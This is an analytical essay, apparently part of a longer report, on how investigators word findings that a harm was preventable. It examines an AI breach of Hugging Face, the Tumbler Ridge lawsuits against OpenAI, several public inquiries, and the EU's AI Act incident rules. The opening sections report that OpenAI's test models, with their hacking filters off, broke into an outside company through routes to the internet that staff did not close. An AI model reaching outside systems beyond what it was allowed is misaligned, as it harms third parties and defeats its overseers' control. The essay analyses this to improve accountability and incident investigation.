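OpenAI's own wording also varies. In its post of the same day, it wrote that the signals *should* have triggered an earlier response, and that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. "Should" is an admission of failure, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible. Neither word implies that an earlier response would have worked. Staff had spotted the problem in May and again in June, and the failure was in deciding what to do next. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*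 therefore misreads the "could" as an admission that OpenAI should have spotted the problem sooner.

The independent researchers, Wijk and colleagues, make no finding on whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach, because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and covered nothing before 26 June. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. In a footnote, the researchers say these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but that assessing whether the filters would have prevented the attack was outside their scope. Their work therefore can't be cited as independent confirmation that the breach was or wasn't preventable.

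### A graded answer

The grades below are judgments, because nobody has enough comparable cases to calculate a probability of necessity. "Probably" means more likely than not, and "unclear" means the evidence doesn't favour either answer.

| What OpenAI could have done | No break-in at Hugging Face by 31 July? | No break-in at any outside company by OpenAI's models in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: stop the affected work until the models were contained | Probably | Unclear |
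| Late May: make a quick repair and carry on | Unclear | Probably not |
| 27 June: stop the test, repair and restart | Probably not | Probably not |
| 27 June: also tell the leaders about the message board | Unclear | Unclear |
| 7 July: keep the tests closed until August, changing nothing else | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| 7 July: restart only after cutting off all known routes to the internet | Probably | Unclear |
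| 8–10 July: extend existing monitoring to the tests | Probably, if staff acted on the alert | Unclear |
| 10 July: stop the tests by the end of the day | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| 16 July: stop the tests when Hugging Face announced the breach | No | No |

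## Worked case: would a report to police have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for breaking its usage policy but had not told the police.

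British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which polices the town. OpenAI could have stopped its own tests in the Hugging Face case, but here it could only have passed on a warning, and the outcome would have depended on what police, judges, doctors and the shooter's family did with it.

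### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a report. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary says OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would report the first account if it found it today.

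Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* quotes a letter to the town from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Altman was in effect accepting that OpenAI should have reported the account, but he could regret not reporting it without believing that a report would have prevented the shooting.

Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that others in the company overruled them. The September plaintiffs blame the company's public relations side, under its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon,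 called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a report. No court has tested these allegations.

The police would have read what the investigators read, so that material matters when judging what a call would have achieved. Who overruled whom matters for blame but not for this question.

The families also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts. That claim depends on a different alternative history, in which she talks to a better chatbot and nobody calls the police. In NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman objects that "what causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear". This is a serious problem for the claim about the chatbot, but less so for the claim about calling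 the police, because taking away someone's guns can prevent a shooting whatever the motive.

### From a phone call to prevention

Here is a version of the province's claim that someone could check: *had OpenAI given the RCMP the user's details and the flagged conversations when it banned her in June 2025, she would not have carried out a mass shooting by the end of February 2026.* For this to be true, five things have to hold:

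1. OpenAI makes the report.
2. The report reaches officers who can act on it.
3. The officers have grounds to act, and do.
4. Their action removes the weapons or changes her course, and the effect lasts until February.
5. She has no other route to an attack.

We can assume the report was made, because the claim is about what would have happened after it. Whether there would have been a report is uncertain only if we are asking about an earlier change, such as a different reporting policy.

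It is less certain that the report would have reached the right officers. After the shooting, O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, so a report in 2025 might have gone through a slower or more general channel. But local officers would have recognised the shooter's name, because police had visited the home several times over several years due to concerns about her mental health (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

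That history would also have helped give them grounds to act. Officers had apprehended her more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, sometimes taking her to hospital, and police had once seized guns from the home. Canada's Criminal Code lets officers seize guns, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to think someone who has them is a danger to themselves or others. Lawyers and firearms instructors told Global News that police may also step in when an unlicensed member of a household can get into the gun safe. The shooter's licence had expired, apparently in 2024.

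OpenAI's reviewers had read the conversations and the police knew this history, but neither had both. Anyone who did would have had more reason for alarm, which is the best argument for the plaintiffs. But OpenAI decided that the conversations showed no imminent plan, and officers might have agreed. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) reports that the RCMP described her as fascinated by firearms in warrant applications after the shooting. It would help to know whether officers had noticed this before June 2025.

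The evidence on whether police action would have had a lasting effect is mixed. Police had already taken guns from the house, but the guns were returned after a court petition. The shooter had also already received psychiatric care. These two measures were the main ones a report could have led to, and neither had prevented the attack.

Three days after the attack, in the RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), police said they had never before seized the shotgun they believe the shooter used at home or the main gun they believe she used at the school. They didn't know where the school gun had come from. Refusing to return the guns they had seized earlier would therefore not, by itself, have removed either weapon.

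A later allegation makes a police visit in June look more promising. *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises an FBI complaint against a Washington state resident accused of conspiring with the shooter. The FBI alleges that about six months before the attack, the shooter told this person she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe and was hiding them in her room. If she took them around August, they may still have been in the safe in June. Police could have removed them, or her mother could have locked them away more securely after the visit.

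But an emergency order removing someone's guns lasts up to 30 days, so one made in June would have expired in July. A judge can also ban someone from having guns for up to five years, and a ban of that length would still have been in force at the time of the shooting in February.

Finally, she might have found another way to carry out an attack. The FBI alleges that she persuaded someone to buy ammunition for her, and that this person also gave her money and advice. Defence lawyers count almost 74,000 texts between the two from 1 August until the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026). This suggests that she was persistent and had help. But the texts came after June, so a police visit could have changed or prevented them. The second ChatGPT account is only weak evidence that she would have got around any obstacle,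 because opening an account is much easier than replacing a gun. A visit could also have made her act sooner.

### "Could have" and "probably would have"

The percentages below are invented only to show how such a calculation works. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Sceptical | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report reaches the right officers | 70% | 85% | 95% |
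| They have grounds to act, and do | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| The effect lasts until February | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| She has no other route | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| **A report prevents the attack** | **5%** | **21%** | **62%** |

"One telephone call could have prevented the tragedy" is true in all three columns. So is the view of British Columbia's premier, David Eby, that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). But civil courts usually require that a call would more likely than not have prevented it, and that is true only in the favourable column. If all four steps were equally likely, each would need a chance of more than 84% for the combined chance to exceed half. The province may well argue at trial that a call would have prevented the shooting, since a complaint only opens the case.

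Multiplying probabilities like this can make the estimate too high or too low. It may come out too low if we ignore that each step depends on the earlier ones. For example, officers who found the conversations alarming enough to visit would also have been more likely to follow up. A sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. And a report could have worked through a seizure, a return to hospital or a more careful parent, so a chain that includes only one of these gives too low an estimate. The third row of the table therefore covers any lasting effect.

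The opposite mistake is to ignore what we know about the shooter. The figures should describe someone who went on to kill eight people, rather than flagged users in general, many of whom may pose no threat. Someone determined enough to do that was probably harder to stop than the average person police visit after a warning.

The evidence made public so far supports "could have". It doesn't establish "probably would have", although it doesn't rule it out either.

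### Where the guns were in June

The total depends most on whether police action would have had a lasting effect. In the middle column, setting that step to 100% raises the total from 21% to 42%, while setting any other step to 100% raises it to 30% at most. In the favourable column, lowering the same step from 80% to 50% reduces the total from 62% to 38%, which changes the answer under the civil standard.

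Whether a report would have prevented the shooting depends largely on where the guns were in June 2025. The shooter's mother had posted a photograph of about half a dozen long guns in a cabinet in August 2024, but CJME reported in the week of the attack that nobody knew whether any of them were used. The RCMP may have traced the gun used at the school since then. If it came from the family safe and was there in June, officers who searched the house could have taken it. If the shooter got it from somewhere else after June, a search would have missed it, and the province would have to show that police or doctors would have changed her mind or kept watching her.

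The court file on the returned guns is the next most useful record, because it should show who asked for them, when, and what persuaded the judge. One expert told Global News that a court might return guns if the person was properly medicated and there had been no incidents for a couple of years. A report from OpenAI could have undermined the reason for returning them if the judge relied on the lack of recent incidents, but it might have mattered less if the judge relied on a promise that the mother would keep the guns locked up. A note from early 2025 in which an officer wanted the guns out of the house but lacked fresh grounds to remove them would be very strong evidence for the plaintiffs.

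A report about the second account might have been more effective than one in June. If OpenAI had discovered that account in the autumn, the police would have been considering a repeat offender who, if the FBI is right, was by then hiding guns in her bedroom. The effect of a police visit would also have had less time to wear off before the shooting. The strength of this version of the claim depends on when she opened the account and what she wrote there.

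### Predicting what other people would have done

Nobody can rerun a constable's conversation with a worried mother, or a judge's decision about a gun cabinet, the way engineers investigating the Hugging Face breach could rerun OpenAI's models. The outcome of either might have depended on small things, such as who was on duty or whether the shooter seemed calm that day.

Investigators can ask the officers what they would have done, but the officers now know what happened. An officer may sincerely believe they would have taken the guns, or may say that nothing could have been done in order to protect a colleague. What police did earlier is better evidence. They had seized guns from this house and taken this person to hospital before, so they were willing to act. Records of how the RCMP handled similar reports from other technology companies in 2025 would be better still, because they would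 show how often such reports led to visits and how often visits led to seizures.

To win its case, British Columbia needs to show that police and health services would have used OpenAI's information well, but it may prefer to defend its own institutions by stressing how little they could have done. If the police would have ignored a report, correcting OpenAI's failure alone would not have saved anyone. The harm would then be overdetermined, as in the example of the filter and the off-duty reviewer.

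Other companies could have sent warnings too. According to *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026), the shooter and the alleged conspirator talked on Discord, a messaging platform, which reported their conversation to the authorities shortly after the attack. An earlier report from Discord might have prevented the attack, but that doesn't make a report from OpenAI less likely to have worked.

### Who can get the records

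OpenAI wants the lawsuits heard in British Columbia. It argues that much of the evidence on causation is there, along with the police officers, mental health workers and school officials, and that a California court can't compel them to provide it (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argues that the case involves the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

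Both are right about different parts of the chain of events. The witnesses and records for OpenAI's decision and the conversations behind it are in California, while nearly everything that would have followed a call to police depends on people in British Columbia. OpenAI's argument is about where to hold the trial, and the company could make it even if a call would certainly have prevented the shooting. News coverage up to 5 December 2026 mentions no ruling on its motions.

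In March, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest that will consider how the shooter obtained her guns and how online platforms share information with police. A jury of five to seven people will hear evidence in public, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. Baidwan said he couldn't compel OpenAI to take part because it is an American company, but he expected most businesses to cooperate (Depner, 2026, *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*). Recent coverage gives no date for the hearings.

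Several opposition politicians want a full public inquiry as well. In Tumbler RidgeLines' *Continued calls for public enquiry*, they ask why the shooter was out of psychiatric care and why the family got the guns back. The answers would help in judging whether police action in June would have had a lasting effect. An inquiry could summon Canadian witnesses, though it too might struggle to obtain records from California.

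On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. If the released conversations include those that OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025, anyone will be able to judge whether they would have given the police grounds to act. The firearms tracing, the court file and the hospital records are still in Canada.

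## Writing a finding that harm was preventable

Even with the firearms tracing and the court file, the jury at the Tumbler Ridge inquest would still have to decide how to word its answer. A preventability finding is an official conclusion about whether someone could have avoided a harm, and how certain that is. Newspapers and lawyers may quote one phrase from it for years, so the difference between "could", "might" and "would" matters more here than in most writing.

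### What investigators may decide

Section 2 of the UK's *Inquiries Act 2005* says that a public inquiry "is not to rule on, and has no power to determine" anyone's civil or criminal liability. It also tells inquiries not to hold back just because readers are likely to infer liability from the facts. According to the government's explanatory notes, this is because inquiries are not courts and exist to restore public confidence and recommend ways of preventing a recurrence. An inquiry's chair can therefore write that an officer should have filed a report the same day, and that a prompt report might have saved lives, but not that the officer's employer owes anyone damages.

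Coroners in England work under a similar restriction. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the "probable cause" of accidents and issues recommendations, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. By contrast, the New Zealand government asked its inquiry into the Christchurch mosque attacks whether any public agency was "at fault".

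Inquiries don't rule on liability, so they also don't have to decide, as a court would, whether prevention was more likely than not. They can report a one-in-five chance that the harm would have been prevented. The four findings below show how investigators have used that freedom.

### Manchester: a chance of unknown size

In May 2017 a suicide bomber, Salman Abedi, killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. Saunders (2023), the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, found in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to take action that "might have prevented the Attack". He could not say, on the balance of probabilities or by any other standard of proof, whether it *would* have. But he did find a "realistic possibility" of obtaining intelligence that might have led to preventive action.

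This cautious wording reflects a chain of events. In the months before the bombing, MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi. The officer who first assessed the second piece thought it might point to something urgent, but didn't discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up that day. Because of the delay, MI5 missed the chance to take an investigative step, which Saunders doesn't describe for reasons of national security but says should have happened. To prevent the bombing, that step would have had to produce useful intelligence, and the intelligence would have had to make MI5 take Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May very seriously. Officers would then have had to stop him at the airport or follow him to the car where he kept his explosives, though he was taking precautions against being watched. The inquiry's expert rated the chance that an airport stop would have dissuaded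 him as "pretty low".

Saunders found other failures that made no difference. MI5 should have shared the first piece of intelligence with counter-terrorism police, but he thought it highly unlikely that sharing alone would have changed the outcome, because MI5 would still have led the response. Police also took too long to obtain call records for a phone a convicted terrorist was using in prison. The phone had called a number that Abedi used, but nobody connected that number with him until after the attack.

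Earlier reviewers had been less critical. MI5 and the police concluded in their own reviews that they would probably not have stopped the plot even if they had opened an investigation. David Anderson, the lawyer who checked those reviews, called it "conceivable" that the agencies might have averted the attack "had the cards fallen differently". Saunders had more time and more documents, and he questioned the officers who had handled the intelligence. MI5's official position was that the officers had taken the intelligence for innocent activity or ordinary crime, but they told him they had considered terrorism.

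JURIST's *Public inquiry concludes Britain security services could have prevented 2017 Manchester Arena attack* (2023) overstates the finding in its headline, although the article says "may have". MI5's director general spoke of a "slim chance", according to ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry*. "May have" and "slim chance" are both compatible with what Saunders wrote. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50%, but Saunders doesn't say he was using it, and he applied the phrase only to obtaining the intelligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that this chance was 45% and that the intelligence would then have had a 30% chance of leading to prevention. The overall chance of prevention would be 13.5%, which most people would call slim.

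The inquiry could be more exact about the emergency response. According to BTW Media's summary, it concluded that with a better response John Atkinson would probably have survived, Saffie-Rose Roussos had a remote possibility of surviving, and the other 20 victims had none. An inquiry can assess each victim's chances separately, using evidence about their injuries, whereas the intelligence question had a single answer that depended on what a secretive man would have done next.

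### Christchurch: no to one question, yes to another

A gunman murdered 51 people at Christchurch's mosques on 15 March 2019. According to the Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Executive summary*, there was "no plausible way he could have been detected except by chance". The commission asked 217 public bodies detailed questions and found that ten held information about him. The only item that referred directly to the attack was an email he sent eight minutes before it began. The rest was scattered through files such as medical and gun-licensing records, which nobody had the job of combining.

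The commissioners criticised the intelligence agencies for concentrating on Islamist terrorism without first assessing other threats. But they concluded in the Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Consolidated findings* that this was not why the agencies failed to detect him.

The negative finding covers only detection, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that the attack was not preventable. Officials had known since 2011 that a terrorist could exploit New Zealand's lax rules on semi-automatic guns. In the same summary, the commissioners write that if the government had dealt with this earlier, "it is likely that there would have been no terrorist attack on 15 March ...". They use weaker words for two other measures. With a public campaign asking people to report suspicions, it was "possible" that somebody would have reported the attacker's preparations. Better protection for crowded places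 "may well" have reduced the number of deaths.

The claim about the gun rules is positive but narrow. It concerns an attack on that date, and leaves open whether he would have attacked later or with other weapons. A simpler alternative was to refuse this man a licence. The commissioners found that police hadn't properly considered whether his two referees knew him well enough. One was a friend from online gaming who had spent about 21 days with him in ten years. Families wanted "greater clarity as to the link between the firearms licence and the attack", the coroner said in RNZ's *Mosque attack inquest provides long overdue answers*. She had already weighed whether to reopen a subject that the commissioners had covered (Windley, 2022, *Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry*).

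At the inquest, Jarrod Gilbert, who studies gangs, testified that the gunman would have struggled to buy weapons from criminals, because they distrust strangers (RNZ). A finding about the licence needs this evidence most, because refusing a licence prevents a shooting only if the applicant can't get a gun some other way.

### Tempe: a car that recorded everything

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB describes the investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Unlike the other three, this investigation had the car's own record of the last few seconds before the crash.

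The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph (NTSB). The NTSB found that an attentive operator "would likely have had enough time" to avoid the crash or reduce its severity (Heavy Duty Trucking).

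We can roughly check the board's finding. At 39 mph a car covers about 17 metres a second, so the system first detected the pedestrian from nearly 100 metres away. Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 36 metres from 40 mph, including the driver's reaction time. The operator had about 17 metres left when she looked up. The board had good reason to say "likely", because people can't see a pedestrian at night as early as a car's sensors can. It also allowed for the crash still happening at a lower speed, so its finding is weaker than "an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash".

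The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's own actions as contributing factors. This is not a reliable ranking of how much each one mattered, because the recording provides far better evidence about whether the operator could have prevented the crash than about the other factors. Uber's managers, for example, could have reviewed how operators behaved but rarely did. The sensor data can't show whether regular reviews would have kept this operator's eyes on the road that evening, because that depends on how the operator would have responded to them.

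### Southport: three grades in one chapter

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The first report of the Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, contains the most confident of these findings. It concludes that if the attacker's parents had done "what they morally ought to have done", he would not have been free to carry out the attack "and it would not therefore have occurred".

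In the week before the attack, the parents learned that their son was secretly collecting deadly weapons and still meant to attack someone outside the home. Fulford concluded that if they had reported this, police would "undoubtedly" have arrested him. Officers would then have found that he had produced ricin, a poison, and had a terrorist manual, and he would probably have stayed in care or custody. This chain of events is short, and he couldn't have attacked the dance class while in custody.

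"Undoubtedly" may still be a little strong. When the same boy carried a knife on a bus in March 2022 and admitted that he meant to use it, police did not arrest him. Fulford attributes this to poor records, which left two trainee constables knowing very little about his past. The parents' information in July 2024 was far more alarming, so an arrest would have been much more likely, but the finding still depends on the police doing better than they did in 2022.

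Fulford worded his finding about the public agencies slightly less strongly. He found it "highly likely" that the attack would not have happened if there had been appropriate arrangements and reasonable resources from December 2019. In 2019 police had searched the boy's devices using very few search terms. Fulford said it "cannot now be determined" whether other terms would have turned up anything worrying, though he considered it a serious possibility.

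Fulford sounded surer when he presented the report. The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry* quotes him as having "no doubt" that the attack would not have happened, but he was describing a different alternative, in which both the agencies and the parents had acted properly. He thought the parents alone could have prevented the attack, so including them justifies the firmer wording. 5 Essex Chambers' *Southport Inquiry’s first Report published*, a summary by a group of barristers, omits this detail and says only that the attacks "could and should have been prevented". Doughty Street Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase One Report*, also by barristers, already discusses the report's bearing on the state's responsibility for foreseeable harm, although Fulford had no power to rule on anyone's liability.

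### A scale of wording

These findings suggest a scale that an investigator could define at the front of a report. The percentages refer to the probability of necessity. They are a proposal, and none of the four inquiries used them.

| Wording | Range of probability | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have prevented it | All above 95% | The alternative removes the means or the opportunity, with no other realistic route to the harm | The Southport parents report what they know |
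| Probably would have | All above 50% | Evidence for every step, strong enough that the combined chance stays above half | An attentive operator in Tempe avoids the crash or reduces its severity |
| A real chance was lost | Above 10%, but not provably above 50% | A definite step that somebody should have taken, and a credible path from it to prevention | MI5 acts promptly on the second piece of intelligence |
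| Probably would not have | All below 50% | Evidence that the harm would have happened despite the alternative | MI5 shares the first piece with police |
| Cannot be determined | From near 0% to near 100% | An account of what evidence is missing, and why | Police search the Southport attacker's devices more thoroughly in 2019 |

"Cannot be determined" describes the state of the evidence. Although it is at the bottom of the table, it isn't the lowest probability, because the true chance could have any value. An agency that lost its records shouldn't be able to present "cannot be determined" as a finding in its favour.

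Almost any failure *might* have mattered, so "lost chance" needs a floor to exclude far-fetched possibilities. Setting it at 10% is a matter of taste. Saunders gave no figure, so placing his finding in that row involves some guesswork.

### Drafting the finding

An investigator can build the sentence in five steps.

1. Name the act or omission, with its date and the person or office responsible. "Systemic failings" is too vague, because nobody can imagine a history in which they are absent.
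2. Describe the alternative and show that it was feasible with the staff, powers and technology of the time. Saunders did this by finding that the missing step was proportionate and justified on what MI5 knew or should have known.
3. State the reading, surgical or backtracking, and what else changes. The Southport parents' phone call alters one week of history. Giving the agencies proper arrangements from December 2019 alters almost five years, in which the boy himself might have turned out differently.
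4. Give the probability or range, for a defined outcome by a defined date, and identify the weakest link in the chain.
5. List everyone who could have made the change, including managers or ministers whose decisions affected several safeguards at once. Criticism of their conduct belongs in a separate sentence, since a failure can be serious and still make no difference.

Redrafted this way, the Manchester finding would be longer than a headline but harder to misquote. It might read: "The officer should have reported the second piece of intelligence the day they assessed it. Assuming Abedi's plans and precautions had been the same, a prompt report would have given MI5 the chance to take an investigative step that was justified at the time. There was a real chance that this would have prevented the attack on 22 May, but we cannot say that it was more likely than not. We are least certain whether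 the step would have revealed enough for officers to follow him on his return."

### "A world that did not exist"

Some safety researchers would prefer that accident investigators not write such sentences. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, argues that when investigators list what people could have done, they describe a world that did not exist instead of explaining what happened. "The officer should have reported it that day" doesn't explain why a competent person, with other work to do and no knowledge of the outcome, thought the report could wait until the next day. Dekker thinks the explanation lies in how the situation looked to the people in it.

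He also objects to how investigators choose their counterfactuals. Once they know the outcome, they can trace a path back from it and find a fork at every point, each of which looks like a decision somebody got wrong. People at the time may not have noticed there was anything to decide. In 2009, after studying eight Swedish investigation manuals, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel made the related point that investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen influence what they look for, and so which causes they find.

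The usual reply is that recommendations depend on counterfactuals. An alarm is worth recommending only if it would help, and the obvious way to check is to ask whether one would have helped in the accident under investigation.

This reply is only half right, because a recommendation is about future cases and so rests on an interventional claim. A measure that would have prevented one disaster can still do harm overall. Saunders worried that MI5 would respond to his finding by treating every scrap of intelligence as a priority, which would have helped with Abedi but would draw officers away from other plots. He asked it not to adopt an "assume the worst" approach.

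The recommendations therefore don't strictly depend on a verdict about the single case. The families still need one, because they want to know whether their children would be alive, and they can't learn that from any account of how things looked to the officers. Dekker's criticism still helps anyone trying to answer them. Saunders got closer to an answer than earlier reviewers largely because he asked frontline officers what they had been thinking, which is the kind of evidence Dekker wants. An investigator who can't explain why someone acted as they did is unlikely to know what would have made them act differently.

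### What AI investigators have now

The NTSB could investigate the Tempe crash because the AI was driving a car. No federal board has the job of investigating when an AI system breaks into a company's servers. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, partly modelled on the NTSB, and METR called for independent root-cause investigations after the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish their agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did (The Next Web). Traces would help show how a breach happened, but they wouldn't show why on-call staff let a test continue, and most claims about prevention depend on that sort of decision.

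For now, much depends on what companies choose to disclose. When OpenAI executive Dean Ball spoke to Axios after the breach, the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though it said it was working on one (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents. Both are law enforcement measures, and staff who fear prosecution may say less than they would to an inquiry that can't rule on liability.

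Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

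Someone already inside the company can see how a decision looked before anyone knows how it will turn out, which no inquiry can do. But what that person is allowed to examine matters as much as access. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach couldn't say whether OpenAI might have prevented it, because their agreement did not let them examine its safeguards. Control over redactions matters too. Saunders decided what to redact, and MI5 had to persuade him that publishing a passage would damage national security. At the labs, the company under examination decides, at least for material it considers confidential.

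### What the EU requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medicine or hiring. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established "a causal link" between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider normally has to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and the most disruptive cases.

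This wording requires less than a finding that the harm was preventable. The provider only has to find a reasonable likelihood that its system helped cause the harm. It doesn't have to work out whether a different decision would have avoided the harm, which would be impossible in 15 days. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a provider can't avoid reporting just because a person acted on the system's output. The weakness is that the provider makes the first judgment about causation, so the 15-day period may never start if the provider sincerely doubts the link.

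Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must document serious incidents, report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. As The Next Web points out, these duties begin once a model is on the market. OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. The Act may still cover any released model that took part, but a lab could have a serious accident with its most powerful model before releasing it and not have to report it to the AI Office. This gap is odd because labs often test their newest models with fewer safeguards than they put on their products.

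### Records and powers

Until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would help any investigator, because if engineers overwrite the only copy of the system while fixing it, nobody can rerun the accident with one thing changed. Engineers should still be able to cut a dangerous system off from the internet.

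To judge whether a different decision would have prevented an AI accident, an investigator would need:

- the exact version of the model, with its instructions, tools and safeguards, in a form that engineers can run again in isolation
- time-stamped logs of what the model did and which systems it reached
- training records, in case training rewarded the behaviour
- every alert, with who received it, what they decided and why
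- messages between the staff who saw the problem and the leaders who could have stopped the work

Labs are most likely to lack the last two, because nobody needs them to run a model. Their absence made it harder to establish what had happened in the Manchester case. Police had found messages between Abedi and a man they later helped to convict of terrorism offences. They believed they had passed the messages to MI5, which said it never received them. Neither organisation had a record of whether the messages were passed on, because nobody kept one at the time. In his 2023 report, eight years after MI5 should have received the messages, Saunders had to decide the question on the balance of probabilities. He found that the police had not handed them over, probably through human error.

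An investigator also needs the power to secure this evidence on the first day and to question the people who made the decisions, rather than a company spokesperson. Saunders published what he safely could and put the rest in a closed volume for readers with security clearance. The investigator of an AI incident could do the same with details of security flaws or model design, as long as the lab doesn't decide what goes into the closed volume.

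## Judging a decision by what was known at the time

An inquiry can find that a harm was preventable without finding that anyone is to blame for it. People who blame someone usually assume that the act made the difference, that the person could have foreseen the risk, and that the choice was unreasonable on the evidence then available. These are separate matters, as some invented cases show:

| Case | Did the act make the difference? | Was the risk foreseeable? | Was the choice reasonable? |
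|---|---|---|---|
| A lab stores its model with the cloud company that has the best security record, and thieves get in through a flaw nobody knew about | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lab installs an urgent security fix that it knows could cause an outage. An outage follows, but without the fix an attack would have caused the same outage | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of three labs releases a system that failed its own safety tests, and all three labs' systems crash a payment network that any one would have crashed | No | Yes | No |
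| A lab releases a model without the usual tests, and the model causes harm of a kind that nobody had imagined and the tests could not have detected | Yes | No | No |

In the last case, releasing the model changed the outcome but skipping the tests did not, because the tests would have found nothing. An inquiry can still criticise the lab for skipping them.

### The estimate that the lab needed

In models A and B, we used the probability of necessity (PN) to answer the counterfactual question of whether the act made the difference. We judge whether the choice was reasonable by an interventional estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk, given what the lab knew on the day of the decision. The lab couldn't have used PN, because nobody can calculate it until the disaster has happened.

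American courts often judge reasonable care by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant may be negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*). When a precaution would only reduce the risk, we multiply the harm by the reduction in probability. For example, if a disaster would cost $1 billion and a pause lowers its probability from 30% to 20%, the pause is worth $100 million.

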